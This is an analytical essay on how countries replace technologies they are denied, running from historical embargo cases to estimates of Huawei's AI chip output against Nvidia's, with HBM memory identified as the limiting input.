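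The full effect took eight or nine years to appear. A patent is supposed to explain an invention well enough for others to use it, but the German company BASF had left critical information out of its application for the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen in the air. American firms needed nearly a decade to reproduce the process. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make a gout drug from a confiscated German patent and failed. Moser and Voena also found that the chemical company Du Pont's own licences raised its inventiveness about four times as much as licences held by other firms did. That fits the Gillis' argument about tacit knowledge, since a company learns most from the processes it runs itself.

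Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that invention in Germany also rose, by 28% in the fields where the Americans had licensed German patents. Both the American chemists and the Germans they were following therefore became more inventive, and the patent counts cannot show whether the gap between them narrowed.

The same war also cut scientists off from each other. Journals from the enemy side arrived late, organisers cancelled international conferences, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted their colleagues from Germany and its allies. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studied the effects in 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930. Citations of recent research from the opposing camp fell by about 85% relative to citations of work from home. Citations of the other side's pre-war research did not fall in the same way, so scientists probably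 left out recent enemy work because they had not seen it, rather than from spite.

To measure the damage, Iaria and colleagues compared scientists whose fields had relied on the best foreign work, such as American biochemists, with scientists whose fields had relied on the best work at home, such as American biologists. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. The first group also produced less research that led to Nobel Prize nominations and fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. Losing access to the top 1% of research, measured by citations, did at least twice as much harm as losing access to the top 3%, and the most productive scientists lost the most.

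This result counts against the relocation claim. Inventors could respond to the cotton shortage by working on the problem it created, but scientists who lost access to knowledge were less able to do their work. The result is only indirectly relevant to today's chip controls, which do not stop a researcher in Shanghai from reading a paper published in California, and Iaria and colleagues note that physically obtaining research has become much easier since the 1920s. It would be more relevant if the leading AI companies stopped publishing their methods. The very best work would then disappear from view first, and Iaria and colleagues found that this was the work scientists could least do without.

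### Governments that built what others refused them

None of these studies traces a single difficult product from a refusal to supply it to a working replacement. The evidence for that has to come from government programmes, which have no comparison group.

The United States, Britain and Canada worked together on the first atomic bombs. In August 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which banned the sharing of nuclear information even with close allies. On 8 January 1947, a small group of British ministers decided to build a bomb anyway, and Britain tested one in October 1952. *What's the Context?* (2022), an account on the British government's history blog, describes the country's finances as desperate and says the spending ministers were not at the meeting. But Britain had scientists returning from the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, and American officials knew that this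 made it the country most likely to build the next bomb.

One month after the British test, the United States tested the first true hydrogen bomb. Britain first tested its own successfully in November 1957, five years later. Production was also slow. Britain had ten atomic bombs in 1955 and fourteen in 1956, and the Royal Air Force arranged to use American bombs until Britain had enough of its own.

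The Soviet Union withdrew its help from China's nuclear weapons programme before China had built a bomb. From 1954 it helped China build a research reactor, find uranium and train specialists, and in 1957 it began to help with uranium enrichment and warhead design too. In June 1959, after relations had worsened, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev broke a promise to deliver a teaching model of an atomic bomb, and by August 1960 the last Soviet nuclear advisers had left. China tested a bomb a little over four years later, on 16 October 1964. Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, describe projects that stalled because equipment had not arrived or designs were unfinished. They conclude that the withdrawal may have slowed China considerably but came far too late to stop it, and perhaps strengthened Mao Zedong's resolve.

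Historians disagree about how much Soviet help contributed. Soviet leaders and scientists said it had saved China at least 15 years. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* rejects that figure and argues that the aid was limited and, in the longer run, a hindrance. China did have other expertise. The Nuclear Museum recounts that Qian Sanqiang, a physicist sometimes called the father of the Chinese bomb, had spent over a decade in France with the nuclear scientists Frédéric and Irène Joliot-Curie. On either view, China spent the four years finishing a programme that already had trained people and half-built plants, so they are a poor guide to how long it would take to start from nothing.

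India is the most useful comparison because it tried to replace two technologies it had been refused at about the same time, with very different results.

In the first case, India wanted an American Cray X-MP supercomputer for weather forecasting in the mid-1980s. After long delays Washington approved a smaller version, and in November 1987 the Indian government assured the Rajya Sabha (1987), the upper house of parliament, that this version met the country's needs. The Americans guarded the machine themselves until 1994. Meanwhile, India set up a Centre for Development of Advanced Computing in August 1988 and gave it three years and about $12 million. Patnaik reports in *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East* that the centre had a prototype in barely two years and delivered the full machine, PARAM, in August 1991, on time and within budget.

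Press coverage oversimplified the story. HPC Select News' *Unable to Buy a Cray, India Builds Its Own Supercomputers* (1993) summarised a Washington Post report that connected India's machines with the blocked sale of another Cray, built for a research institute in Bangalore. That sale collapsed in December 1992, more than a year after PARAM was finished. The newsletter also said that Indian machines now competed with Crays. PARAM could theoretically do a billion calculations a second, but Patnaik reports that it managed between 100 and 200 million in real applications. Its engineers had developed nearly everything else themselves but imported the processors, getting round the earlier refusal by connecting 256 modest chips that anyone could buy.

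It wasn't cheap either. Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993) reported that it took 370 million rupees and 300 person-years of work, when an advanced Cray cost up to 300 million rupees. By 1996 the centre had sold 30 PARAMs, four of them abroad. But *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reported that when Washington relaxed its restrictions, Indian laboratories that had built their own supercomputers wanted Crays again. An engineer who had helped move a weather program from the Cray to PARAM said the results were inexact and the performance unstable. He had since gone to work for Cray's owner. The head of the Indian centre replied that the program had been written for a Cray and that PARAM had met the benchmarks anyway.

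The second refused technology was a cryogenic rocket engine, which burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen and can lift heavier satellites. An Indian study recommended building one at home in 1983, according to the Observer Research Foundation's *GSLV success a major technology boost*. India preferred to buy, and in January 1991 it signed a contract with the Soviet agency Glavkosmos for engines and the know-how to make them. In May 1992 the United States imposed two years of sanctions on both sides for breaching an international agreement on missile technology. The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) quotes an official at the Indian space agency, ISRO, who had seen the sanctions coming but found that nobody would listen. Russia gave way to American pressure and in January 1994 agreed to supply seven engines without the know-how, according to SpaceTech Asia, and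 ISRO decided to develop its own.

Although ISRO could now take a finished engine apart, it still needed 20 years to fly a home-made version successfully. On the first attempt, in 2010, a pump failed and the engine stopped after two seconds, sending the rocket into the Bay of Bengal (Davis, 2014). The first success came on 5 January 2014, nearly 22 years after the sanctions. The government told the Parliament of India (2014) that India was the sixth nation to prove the technology. Frontline's *Russian route* notes that the engineers had modelled the engine entirely on the Russian one.

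The contrast supports the Gillis' claim about stolen designs. The computer builders could buy the hardest component, and if a board failed they could swap it the same afternoon. The rocket engineers had to make the hardest parts themselves, and a failure in flight destroyed a rocket and set them back several years. Money may also have played a role, but the engine evidently took a long time to build even with a complete example to copy.

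A more recent case comes from the chip industry. In July 2019, during a quarrel over wartime forced labour, Japan began to require individual licences for exports of three materials to South Korea, including the photoresist and very pure hydrogen fluoride that chip factories use. Korean chipmakers kept running, helped by stocks and by licences that Japan went on granting. Within a year Korean firms were producing more of the hydrogen fluoride themselves. By 2022 Japan's share of Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports had fallen from about 40% to under 10%, but its share of photoresist imports was still around three-quarters. The two governments settled the dispute in 2023. Korea made quick progress only on hydrogen fluoride, the simpler material, even though it had experienced chemical companies and two of the world's largest chipmakers, Samsung and SK Hynix, to test what they made.

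### Why Soviet computers stayed behind

From around 1950, the United States and its allies coordinated an embargo on strategic goods for the Soviet bloc, including advanced computers. Soviet engineers designed some good machines, but in the late 1960s the government decided to base its main family of computers on IBM's System/360, which IBM had announced in 1964. The first copies reached users around 1972, when IBM was already selling the 360's successor. Much the same happened with chips, and the Soviet Union never caught up in either technology.

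Historians disagree about whether the embargo or the Soviet system was to blame for the Soviet lag in computing. Those who blame the embargo can cite blocked sales, such as the Carter administration's 1977 refusal to let Moscow buy a fast Control Data computer. They can also cite Soviet intelligence's efforts to obtain Western chips and chipmaking equipment, which would have made little sense if the same goods had been easy to buy or make. The other side blames planners who rewarded factories for quantity, ministries that would not cooperate, and the absence of a consumer market. The historian Chris Miller emphasizes the decision to copy Western chips. A factory that copies last year's chip is necessarily behind, and its engineers learn less than those who had to work out how to make the original.

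The evidence probably can't separate the two causes, because each made the other worse. An embargo does more harm to a country whose industry is bad at making replacements, and an inefficient industry matters less to a country that can import. East Germany, which had the same economic system and was under the same embargo, spent heavily on chips in the 1980s and presented a one-megabit memory chip to its leader, Erich Honecker, in 1988. By then Japanese companies were producing such chips in huge numbers, which East Germany never did. The Soviet case shows that a large, technically educated country with determined leaders can stay behind for forty years, but not that a country with competing private companies and a large home market would do the same.

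### Fixed targets and moving targets

An atomic bomb of the 1945 type worked as well in 1964 as it had in 1945, whatever the Americans had built since, so a country developing one had a fixed goal. If a country wants its computer industry to match the leader's, its goal keeps advancing because the leader's products improve in the meantime.

| Case and start of cut-off | First working substitute | Parity with the supplier | Target | Skills beforehand |
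|---|---|---|---|---|
| British atomic bomb, 1946 | 6 years | Hydrogen bomb 5 years behind, far fewer weapons | Fixed for one bomb, moving for an arsenal | Manhattan Project veterans |
| Chinese atomic bomb, 1960 | 4 years | Not in numbers of weapons | Fixed for one bomb, moving for an arsenal | Soviet-trained staff, half-built plants |
| Indian supercomputer, about 1987 | 4 years | Doubtful, and users still wanted Crays in 1996 | Moving | Computer scientists, imported processors |
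| Indian cryogenic engine, 1992 | 22 years | 22 years, with the Russian engine it copied | Fixed | Rocket engineers, finished engines to study |
| Soviet mainframes, about 1950 | Copy of the IBM 360 about 8 years after its announcement | Never | Moving | Experienced computer designers |
| South Korean hydrogen fluoride, 2019 | Under 1 year | Soon, for some grades | Nearly fixed | Chemical firms, world-class customers |

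Catching up is much harder when the leader keeps improving. Suppose the leader's chips double in performance every two years and the follower's are a quarter as good. If the follower improves at the same pace, it reaches the leader's present level in four years, but its chips are still a quarter as good as the leader's. To catch up in six years, it has to make up the two doublings it lacks and match the three the leader will add. That requires five doublings, or one about every 14 months.

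Whether a target is fixed depends on the question as well as the technology. For Chinese companies, running a million copies of a model as capable as Mythos Preview is a fixed target, while matching the best American models at the end of 2028 is a moving one. The Chinese atomic bomb was a fixed target, so it is the wrong kind of case to cite in an argument about matching the leader.

The bombs also differ from AI chips in how many a country needs. One successful test changed how other countries treated Britain and China, and a dozen weapons were worth having. AI processors are worth very little in such small numbers, so a country gains much less from its first working chip than from its first working bomb.

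### The cases that nobody writes about

In five of the six cases in the table, the excluded country had some kind of substitute within about eight years. Five in six is not a reliable base rate, since these cases are famous largely because something came of them. A programme that a ministry closed after ten years usually has only a file in an archive, so it is easier to miss than one that ended in a working bomb or a rocket launch and has official histories.

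An invented example shows how much this can distort the rate. Suppose there were 20 cut-offs, and the excluded country found a substitute within ten years in eight of them. Historians write about all eight successes but only two of the twelve failures. A reader who collects the published cases finds eight successes out of ten and concludes that substitution works 80% of the time, when the true rate is 40%.

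Lists of what countries achieve when others refuse to help them usually leave out failures such as India's jet engine and Libya's nuclear programme. India began developing the Kaveri engine for its Tejas fighter in the 1980s, but the Tejas flies with an American engine. Libya bought equipment for enriching uranium and gave up its programme in 2003 without having produced a weapon.

There is also a bias in the opposite direction. Nobody writes a history of a buyer who loses one supplier and signs with another the following week, either. Governments also tend to restrict what they believe is hard to replace, so the cut-offs that draw attention are harder to overcome than the average interruption of trade. And an effort still under way can look like a failure until it succeeds, as the cryogenic engine would have in 2010, when 18 years had passed and a rocket had fallen into the sea.

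The natural experiments suffer less from these problems. Juhász included departments that had no spindles, and Moser and Voena included thousands of chemical fields in which nothing happened, so their results describe the typical response rather than the memorable one. But researchers chose which events to study, and a blockade with no visible effect would have been a less attractive subject.

One remedy is to fix the list before looking at the outcomes, for example by taking every item that a particular embargo covered and checking what the excluded country was making ten years later. Without such a list, the six cases are better used to see which conditions went with fast or slow substitution. A first substitute generally took a few years when people had already done the work or could buy the hardest component, and decades when they had to learn a process with little room for error themselves.

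### Which cases resemble advanced chips

No single earlier case fits, because a cut-off in chips can take away different things. If a country loses only finished processors and can still buy the machines to make its own, its position is like that of the French spinners. Foreign competition disappears, the technology stays available, and home production may well grow fast. If it loses the most advanced processors but can buy ordinary ones in quantity, its engineers can connect many weaker chips, as PARAM's did. The result might resemble PARAM, which arrived on schedule but cost more than the product it replaced and delivered between a tenth and a fifth of its advertised speed on real work. Software for connecting chips has improved enormously since 1991, however, so that ratio does not predict how a modern data centre would perform.

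A country that also loses the machines and the engineers who service them is in a position more like India's with the cryogenic engine. It may own examples and have the drawings, but it has to discover for itself why its own versions fail. Chipmaking has one advantage over rocketry, since a factory can process thousands of wafers and learn from each batch, while ISRO waited years between flights. But chipmaking also has many more steps to get right. For materials, South Korea is the natural comparison, though an imperfect one, because Japan never fully stopped selling to it and other countries sold similar products.

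The Soviet case is the closest in other respects. The embargo involved several countries and lasted for decades, the product had to be mass-produced, and the leader kept improving it. The follower also did worst in this case, and historians are least sure how much the embargo contributed. American controls on China since 2022 share most of those features, but China entered them with far stronger companies and much closer ties to the world's chip industry than the Soviet Union ever had. A forecast based on the Soviet record should therefore assume that China will do better, though we can't tell from that record by how many years.

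## Finding the input that limits home production

History leaves a wide range for China, from a few years to several decades. Figures from Chinese factories can narrow it. Because every AI chip needs several inputs at once, a forecaster can list them, work out how many chips each would allow if all the others were plentiful, and take the smallest answer. For each input:

chips allowed = (amount supplied × chipmaker's share of it × yield) ÷ amount needed per chip

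Yield is the share of manufactured parts that work. The input with the smallest result is the limiting input.

In September 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis looked for the input that limits production of Huawei's Ascend 910C. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Dylan Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that China's factories could make enough processor dies for more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. Each 910C also needs eight stacks of HBM, and they expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce only about 2 million stacks. That is enough for 250,000 chips, or 300,000 at the top of their range. Memory was the limiting input by a wide margin, so doubling the supply of dies would not have increased production.

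Taking the smallest answer assumes that one input can't replace another, as the car factory can't use engines in place of gearboxes. But designers can change what a chip needs, as Huawei soon did.

### How Huawei gets to 1.5 million chips

In an AI chip, one or more logic dies do the arithmetic. The HBM beside them is made of stacked DRAM dies, the ordinary working memory of computers. Both sit on an interposer, usually a slice of silicon, with thousands of short, fine wires that connect them.

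Huawei's chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same logic dies. The 950DT has HBM and moves 4 terabytes a second. The 950PR moves 1.6 terabytes a second, probably because it uses something close to LPDDR, a cheaper memory that CXMT already made in quantity. Epoch AI explains that the slower version is still useful for processing a user's prompt, because the chip does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches, so slow memory delays it little. Fast memory matters much more when the chip generates the answer, because it has to fetch the model's parameters over and over.

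Epoch AI's 2026 model of Huawei adds up the number of chips that each source of memory could support. The last column converts these totals into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022.

| Source of memory | Chip | Number in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-bandwidth memory, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
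| Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | about 340,000 |
| Chinese HBM from CXMT and the smaller XMC | 950DT | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | about 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | about 880,000 |

The stockpile figure shows how such an estimate works. Before American controls on HBM took effect at the end of 2024, Chinese firms had bought about 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each, or 208 million gigabytes. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of this, about 166 million, went to Huawei. By the end of 2025, Huawei had made roughly 300,000 of the older 910B, with 64 gigabytes each, and 610,000 910Cs, with 128 gigabytes each. If one package in five failed, those chips used about 122 million gigabytes. The remaining 45 million would be enough for 280,000 working 910Cs. Some of the HBM in the 2025 chips was smuggled in that year, which left enough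 of the stockpile for another 150,000 910Cs.

Some rows are less reliable than others. The 750,000 is Huawei's reported production target, so half of the total depends on Huawei meeting it. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, but both figures may reflect Huawei's plans.

Only 240,000 of the chips use Chinese HBM, close to what Patel and colleagues had forecast a year earlier. This only weakly confirms their forecast, because Epoch AI takes its figures for CXMT's HBM wafers from SemiAnalysis. Patel and colleagues also predicted that Huawei could not make even 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They had considered slower memory and dismissed it as unsuitable for the leading language models. If Huawei reaches 1.5 million, the 950PR will be the main reason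 they were wrong about the number of chips.

### Why counting chips misleads

In 2025, Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips and Huawei made about 800,000, less than a fifth as many. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million in 2026 and Huawei about a quarter as many.

Huawei's output is about a quarter of Nvidia's in number of chips but under 4% in computing power, or 6% at the optimistic end of Epoch AI's range. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a compact number format common in AI, by the H100's. The H100 can do 1,979 trillion such operations a second and the Ascend 950 about 1,000 trillion, so a 950 counts as half an H100. Nvidia's 2026 chips average almost four H100-equivalents. Huawei's 1.5 million chips come to about 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's 5.9 million to about 23 million.

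Epoch AI rates the older 910C at about 0.8 of an H100, higher than the newer 950. The 910C cannot do 8-bit arithmetic directly, so Epoch AI compares it at 16 bits, which somewhat overstates its relative performance. It also has larger logic dies, many of which came from TSMC. The 910Cs make up 29% of Huawei's chips for the year but nearly 40% of its computing power, and they depend on a stockpile of foreign memory that Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. Huawei will have to replace that memory to reach the same total in 2027.

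Peak arithmetic speed is an incomplete measure of useful work because it leaves out memory, the links between chips, and software. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's less mature software widens the gap in practice. The ratio also does not compare the two countries as a whole, because it omits Google's and Amazon's chips on one side and, on the other, those of Cambricon, a Chinese rival of Huawei, and the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies import or rent.

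### Why memory is the limit now

Prices can reveal a limiting input because buyers bid more for whatever is holding up production. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), which relays an investigation by The Information, reports that Huawei has asked some customers for its next chip, the 960DT, to find the HBM themselves. A broker in Shenzhen said that one unit of HBM3E, a recent generation, cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. The investigation relies heavily on anonymous dealers, but if Huawei is asking customers to supply memory, it probably has enough demand for its chips.

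The same method applies to HBM itself. CXMT has enough ordinary DRAM. It had 10% of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, making it the fourth-largest supplier, and it planned to devote less than a tenth of its DRAM wafers to HBM that year. The hard part is turning DRAM into working stacks. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported in October that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like HBM3, the previous generation. At a yield of 25%, CXMT would need 30,000 wafers to get as much usable memory as SK Hynix gets from about 11,000.

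The latest reports suggest that Epoch AI's figure for Chinese HBM in 2026 is too high. CXMT was planning only limited production of HBM3E by the end of the year. In *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, published on 25 November, Downing (2026) wrote that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping its own brand without saying who made it. According to *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026), a summary of brokers' research on the Chinese investment site 中财网, the 950DT would be available in volume only at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. If every 950DT slipped into 2027, Huawei's total for 2026 would fall to about 1.2 million chips and 720,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% of Nvidia's.

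Huawei also plans to present an HBM design with twice the data-pin density of the chips Samsung and SK Hynix mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). This could make each stack faster but would not by itself increase the number of working stacks.

Chinese HBM production should nevertheless grow quickly. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the number of wafers it starts for HBM each month from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Chip output will lag behind these figures, because a factory that reaches 30,000 wafers a month in December ran below that rate earlier in the year, and Epoch AI allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. Accounting for both reduces Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM by three quarters.

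### Why performance per chip matters more from 2028

If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, Nvidia's computing output would be almost 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028. The 2026 gap given earlier, about 25 times, is much smaller because it includes Huawei chips with foreign or slower memory. Epoch AI splits the gap into two factors, how much usable HBM each company has and how much computing power it attaches to each gigabyte.

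| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, using Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | almost 200 times | about 100 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

HBM still limits the number of chips Huawei can make in 2028, and doubling the supply would roughly double Huawei's output. But more memory would do less to close the gap, because Nvidia would get nine times as much computing power from every gigabyte. Epoch AI tested this with an implausibly large amount of smuggled HBM, ten times Huawei's domestic supply in 2028. Huawei's output would still be only 11% of Nvidia's.

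Huawei's own designs explain part of the change. The 960DT has twice the computing power of the 950DT but three times the memory (288 gigabytes) of the 950DT version that Epoch AI expects to ship in 2026. The extra memory may be sensible for running large models, but each gigabyte of scarce HBM then supports less arithmetic.

The more lasting problem is the size of the transistors. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million per square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips fits about 224 million. Without EUV machines, SMIC will probably stay about that far behind for the rest of the decade, so Huawei has to improve in other ways.

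One option is to make each die larger, but defects land more or less at random, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. The yield is about e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres with a yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, a 400-square-millimetre die would have a yield of about 35%, a 665-square-millimetre die 18% and an 800-square-millimetre die 12%. This is probably why Huawei went from two dies of about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to two of about 400 in the 950, even though the change reduced the 950's computing power.

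Huawei can also put more dies in each package. It plans to quadruple performance between the 950 and the 970, scheduled for late 2028. SMIC's next process should raise transistor density by only about 20%, so most of the improvement has to come from using more silicon. Adding dies avoids the poor yield of very large ones, but a package that fails then wastes more good parts, and the extra dies use more of SMIC's wafers. While HBM is the limiting input, adding dies can be worthwhile, since it provides more computing power per gigabyte of memory. If Huawei adds enough dies, though, logic wafers will become the limiting input instead.

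The third option is to stack logic dies on top of each other, which Huawei calls LogicFolding. Huawei reports a 54% increase in transistor density for its first phone chip made this way. Stacking also shortens some of the wires inside a chip, which lets it run faster. However, it doesn't make the transistors smaller or more efficient, and the second layer uses additional wafer area. If a factory bonds whole wafers before it can sort out the bad dies, a stack works only if both layers do. With the yields in Epoch AI's example, about half of the stacked phone chips would work, but fewer than 2% of stacks made from 800-square-millimetre dies would. Stacked dies are also harder to cool. The plan is plausible because China has experienced packaging firms and can still import most of the bonding equipment, but Huawei does not intend to use stacking in an Ascend chip until 2030. Nvidia will reportedly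 start stacking logic in 2028, with much denser dies.

Epoch AI concludes that Huawei's chips will remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Huawei's 970 chip would roughly match the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, which came out in late 2024.

### More favourable readings

Patel and colleagues are much more optimistic about SMIC than about CXMT. They estimate that SMIC's capacity for chips at 7 nanometres and below was 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and will be 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and they call these estimates conservative. They also think China could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year from less than half of CXMT's wafers once it has installed the equipment. Twenty million stacks would supply 5 million 950DTs, or about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, which would be more than 10% of Nvidia's output in 2026. A faster conversion at CXMT could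 therefore improve Huawei's position a great deal.

Other analysts doubt that there would be enough logic dies to match. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, treat SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate constraint than Chinese design skill. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* (2026) describes advanced logic, HBM and advanced packaging as severely constrained. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, SMIC wants to raise its output at 7 and 5 nanometres fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month. That implies a starting output of about 20,000 wafers a month, less than half of Patel and colleagues' figure for the end of 2025.

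The difference could change which input limits production. If SMIC has 20,000 wafers a month instead of 60,000, and everything else in Patel and colleagues' calculation stays the same, it could supply dies for about 1.7 million 910Cs in 2026 instead of 5 million. That is barely more than the number of Ascends Huawei plans to ship, and phone makers and rival chip designers want the same wafers. The 950's smaller dies would allow more dies per wafer, but would still leave little surplus. Epoch AI assumes that HBM runs short first, and says its figures are upper limits if logic dies or packaging run short before HBM.

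Outsiders know less about SMIC's yields than about CXMT's. Tom's Hardware says only that SMIC gets substantially fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC at a similar level. It also cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from the start of a wafer to the finished package, versus about three months for similar chips at TSMC. Slow production delays both the chips and what engineers learn from each batch, though it doesn't reduce the number of wafers a factory can start. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a July 2026 teardown of a Huawei phone chip, which found that SMIC was packing transistors more densely but remained well behind its global competitors in efficiency.

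Sales figures look better for China. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, because of orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. This is compatible with Epoch AI's model, in which Huawei nearly doubles its number of chips. Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter, 90.8% of it from China. But the AI-related products that SMIC's co-chief executive singled out were power, memory and controller chips, not the processors at issue here. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, also interprets the industry's first-half results as a success in older kinds of chips.

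The sales figures show that Chinese chipmakers have enough customers. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter while the company raised prices. A closed market gives a newcomer with idle machines useful practice, but SMIC has few idle machines. The controls may still have helped by persuading investors to pay for new factories, and their effect will depend on which machines those factories can get.

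Huawei is most competitive in linking chips together. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which it planned to ship at the end of 2026, connects 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard system connects 72. On paper, though, one SuperPoD has the computing power of about 4,100 H100s, roughly as much as 15 Nvidia racks filled with the company's average 2026 chip. Inside an Nvidia rack, all 72 chips can exchange data at full speed at the same time, while in a SuperPoD, data for a distant chip has to pass through shared links that may be congested. Some models suit this arrangement, especially those that consist of many small "expert" networks and use only a few at a time, since the experts can sit on different chips and exchange short messages. Huawei has not published measurements of how well the system performs on other work.

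Large systems also need a lot of power. Tom's Hardware reports that an earlier Huawei system with 384 chips draws nearly four times as much as a comparable one from Nvidia, though China can probably afford the electricity. Linking chips also doesn't increase the number available. All 320,000 of the 950DT chips in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would fill only 39 SuperPoDs.

Epoch AI found that Huawei might equal Nvidia on one measure of cost, bandwidth per dollar, which matters to anyone who mainly runs models rather than training them. Nvidia's B300 costs about $40,000 and moves 8 terabytes of data a second. Huawei's 950DT moves 4 terabytes a second, and Epoch AI assumed it would cost $20,000. But in September 2026, Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, up 20% to 50% in two months, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as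 memory shortage hits* (2026). At that price, a dollar buys about half as much bandwidth from Huawei as from Nvidia. The shortage of HBM had ended the parity before the 950DT was available in volume.

### Which assumptions matter most

The estimate depends most on what is counted. In the same model, Huawei's 2026 output is 25% of Nvidia's in chips, just under 4% in computing power, and about 0.5% in computing power from Chinese HBM alone. The chip count is a poor measure of AI capability. The second figure is the best guide to what Huawei can deliver in 2026, and the third is the best guide to what it could deliver if foreign memory ran out and nobody wanted the slower 950PR.

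The 2028 estimate depends heavily on how quickly CXMT adds HBM capacity and improves its yield. If the yield rose from 25% to SK Hynix's 70%, the same wafers would give nearly three times as much memory. The estimate also depends on how much memory Nvidia puts in its main chip that year. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes, while early reports said 1 terabyte. At 1 terabyte, the same supply of HBM would make only a quarter as many chips. Epoch AI tried to allow for such uncertainty, and even at the extremes of its ranges, Nvidia's output is more than 20 times what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM.

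How bad these forecasts look for Huawei also depends on whether its output is compared with a fixed level or with Nvidia's growing output. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would grow about eightfold between 2026 and 2028, from roughly 120,000 H100-equivalents to about 1 million, but only from about 0.5% of Nvidia's output to 1%. In a rough and deliberately optimistic scenario for 2030, Epoch AI supposes that China has capacity for 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of it for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That would be at most 18% of what Nvidia may produce in 2028, but half to three-quarters of what Nvidia is producing in 2026.

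## Estimating how many years a substitute will take

The number of chips Huawei can make around 2030 depends on whether SMIC and CXMT can keep adding machines. Chinese companies already make many of these machines. According to Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*, China has a potential rival to the world's leading toolmakers in every step of chipmaking except lithography. Lithography is therefore the hardest test of the claim that AI development would move to other suppliers, and ASML's history provides dates for measuring China's progress.

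### How the machines print a chip

In an immersion DUV machine, an argon fluoride laser produces ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The light passes through the mask, and a large lens shrinks the pattern and projects it onto a small area of the wafer. A layer of very pure water between the lens and the wafer lets the machine focus the light more sharply than it could through air. The light changes the photoresist, and the machine repeats the exposure until it has covered the wafer. A chemical bath then washes away part of the photoresist, and other machines etch the remaining pattern into the wafer. The factory repeats the whole process for dozens of layers, each of which has to line up with those below.

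A standard formula gives the narrowest lines that a machine can print in an evenly spaced row:

line width = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how well the optics collect and focus light, and is about 1.35 in the best immersion machines. The factor k depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The single-exposure limit for immersion DUV is therefore 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. A chip labelled "7-nanometre" actually needs lines of roughly 15 to 20 nanometres in its finest rows.

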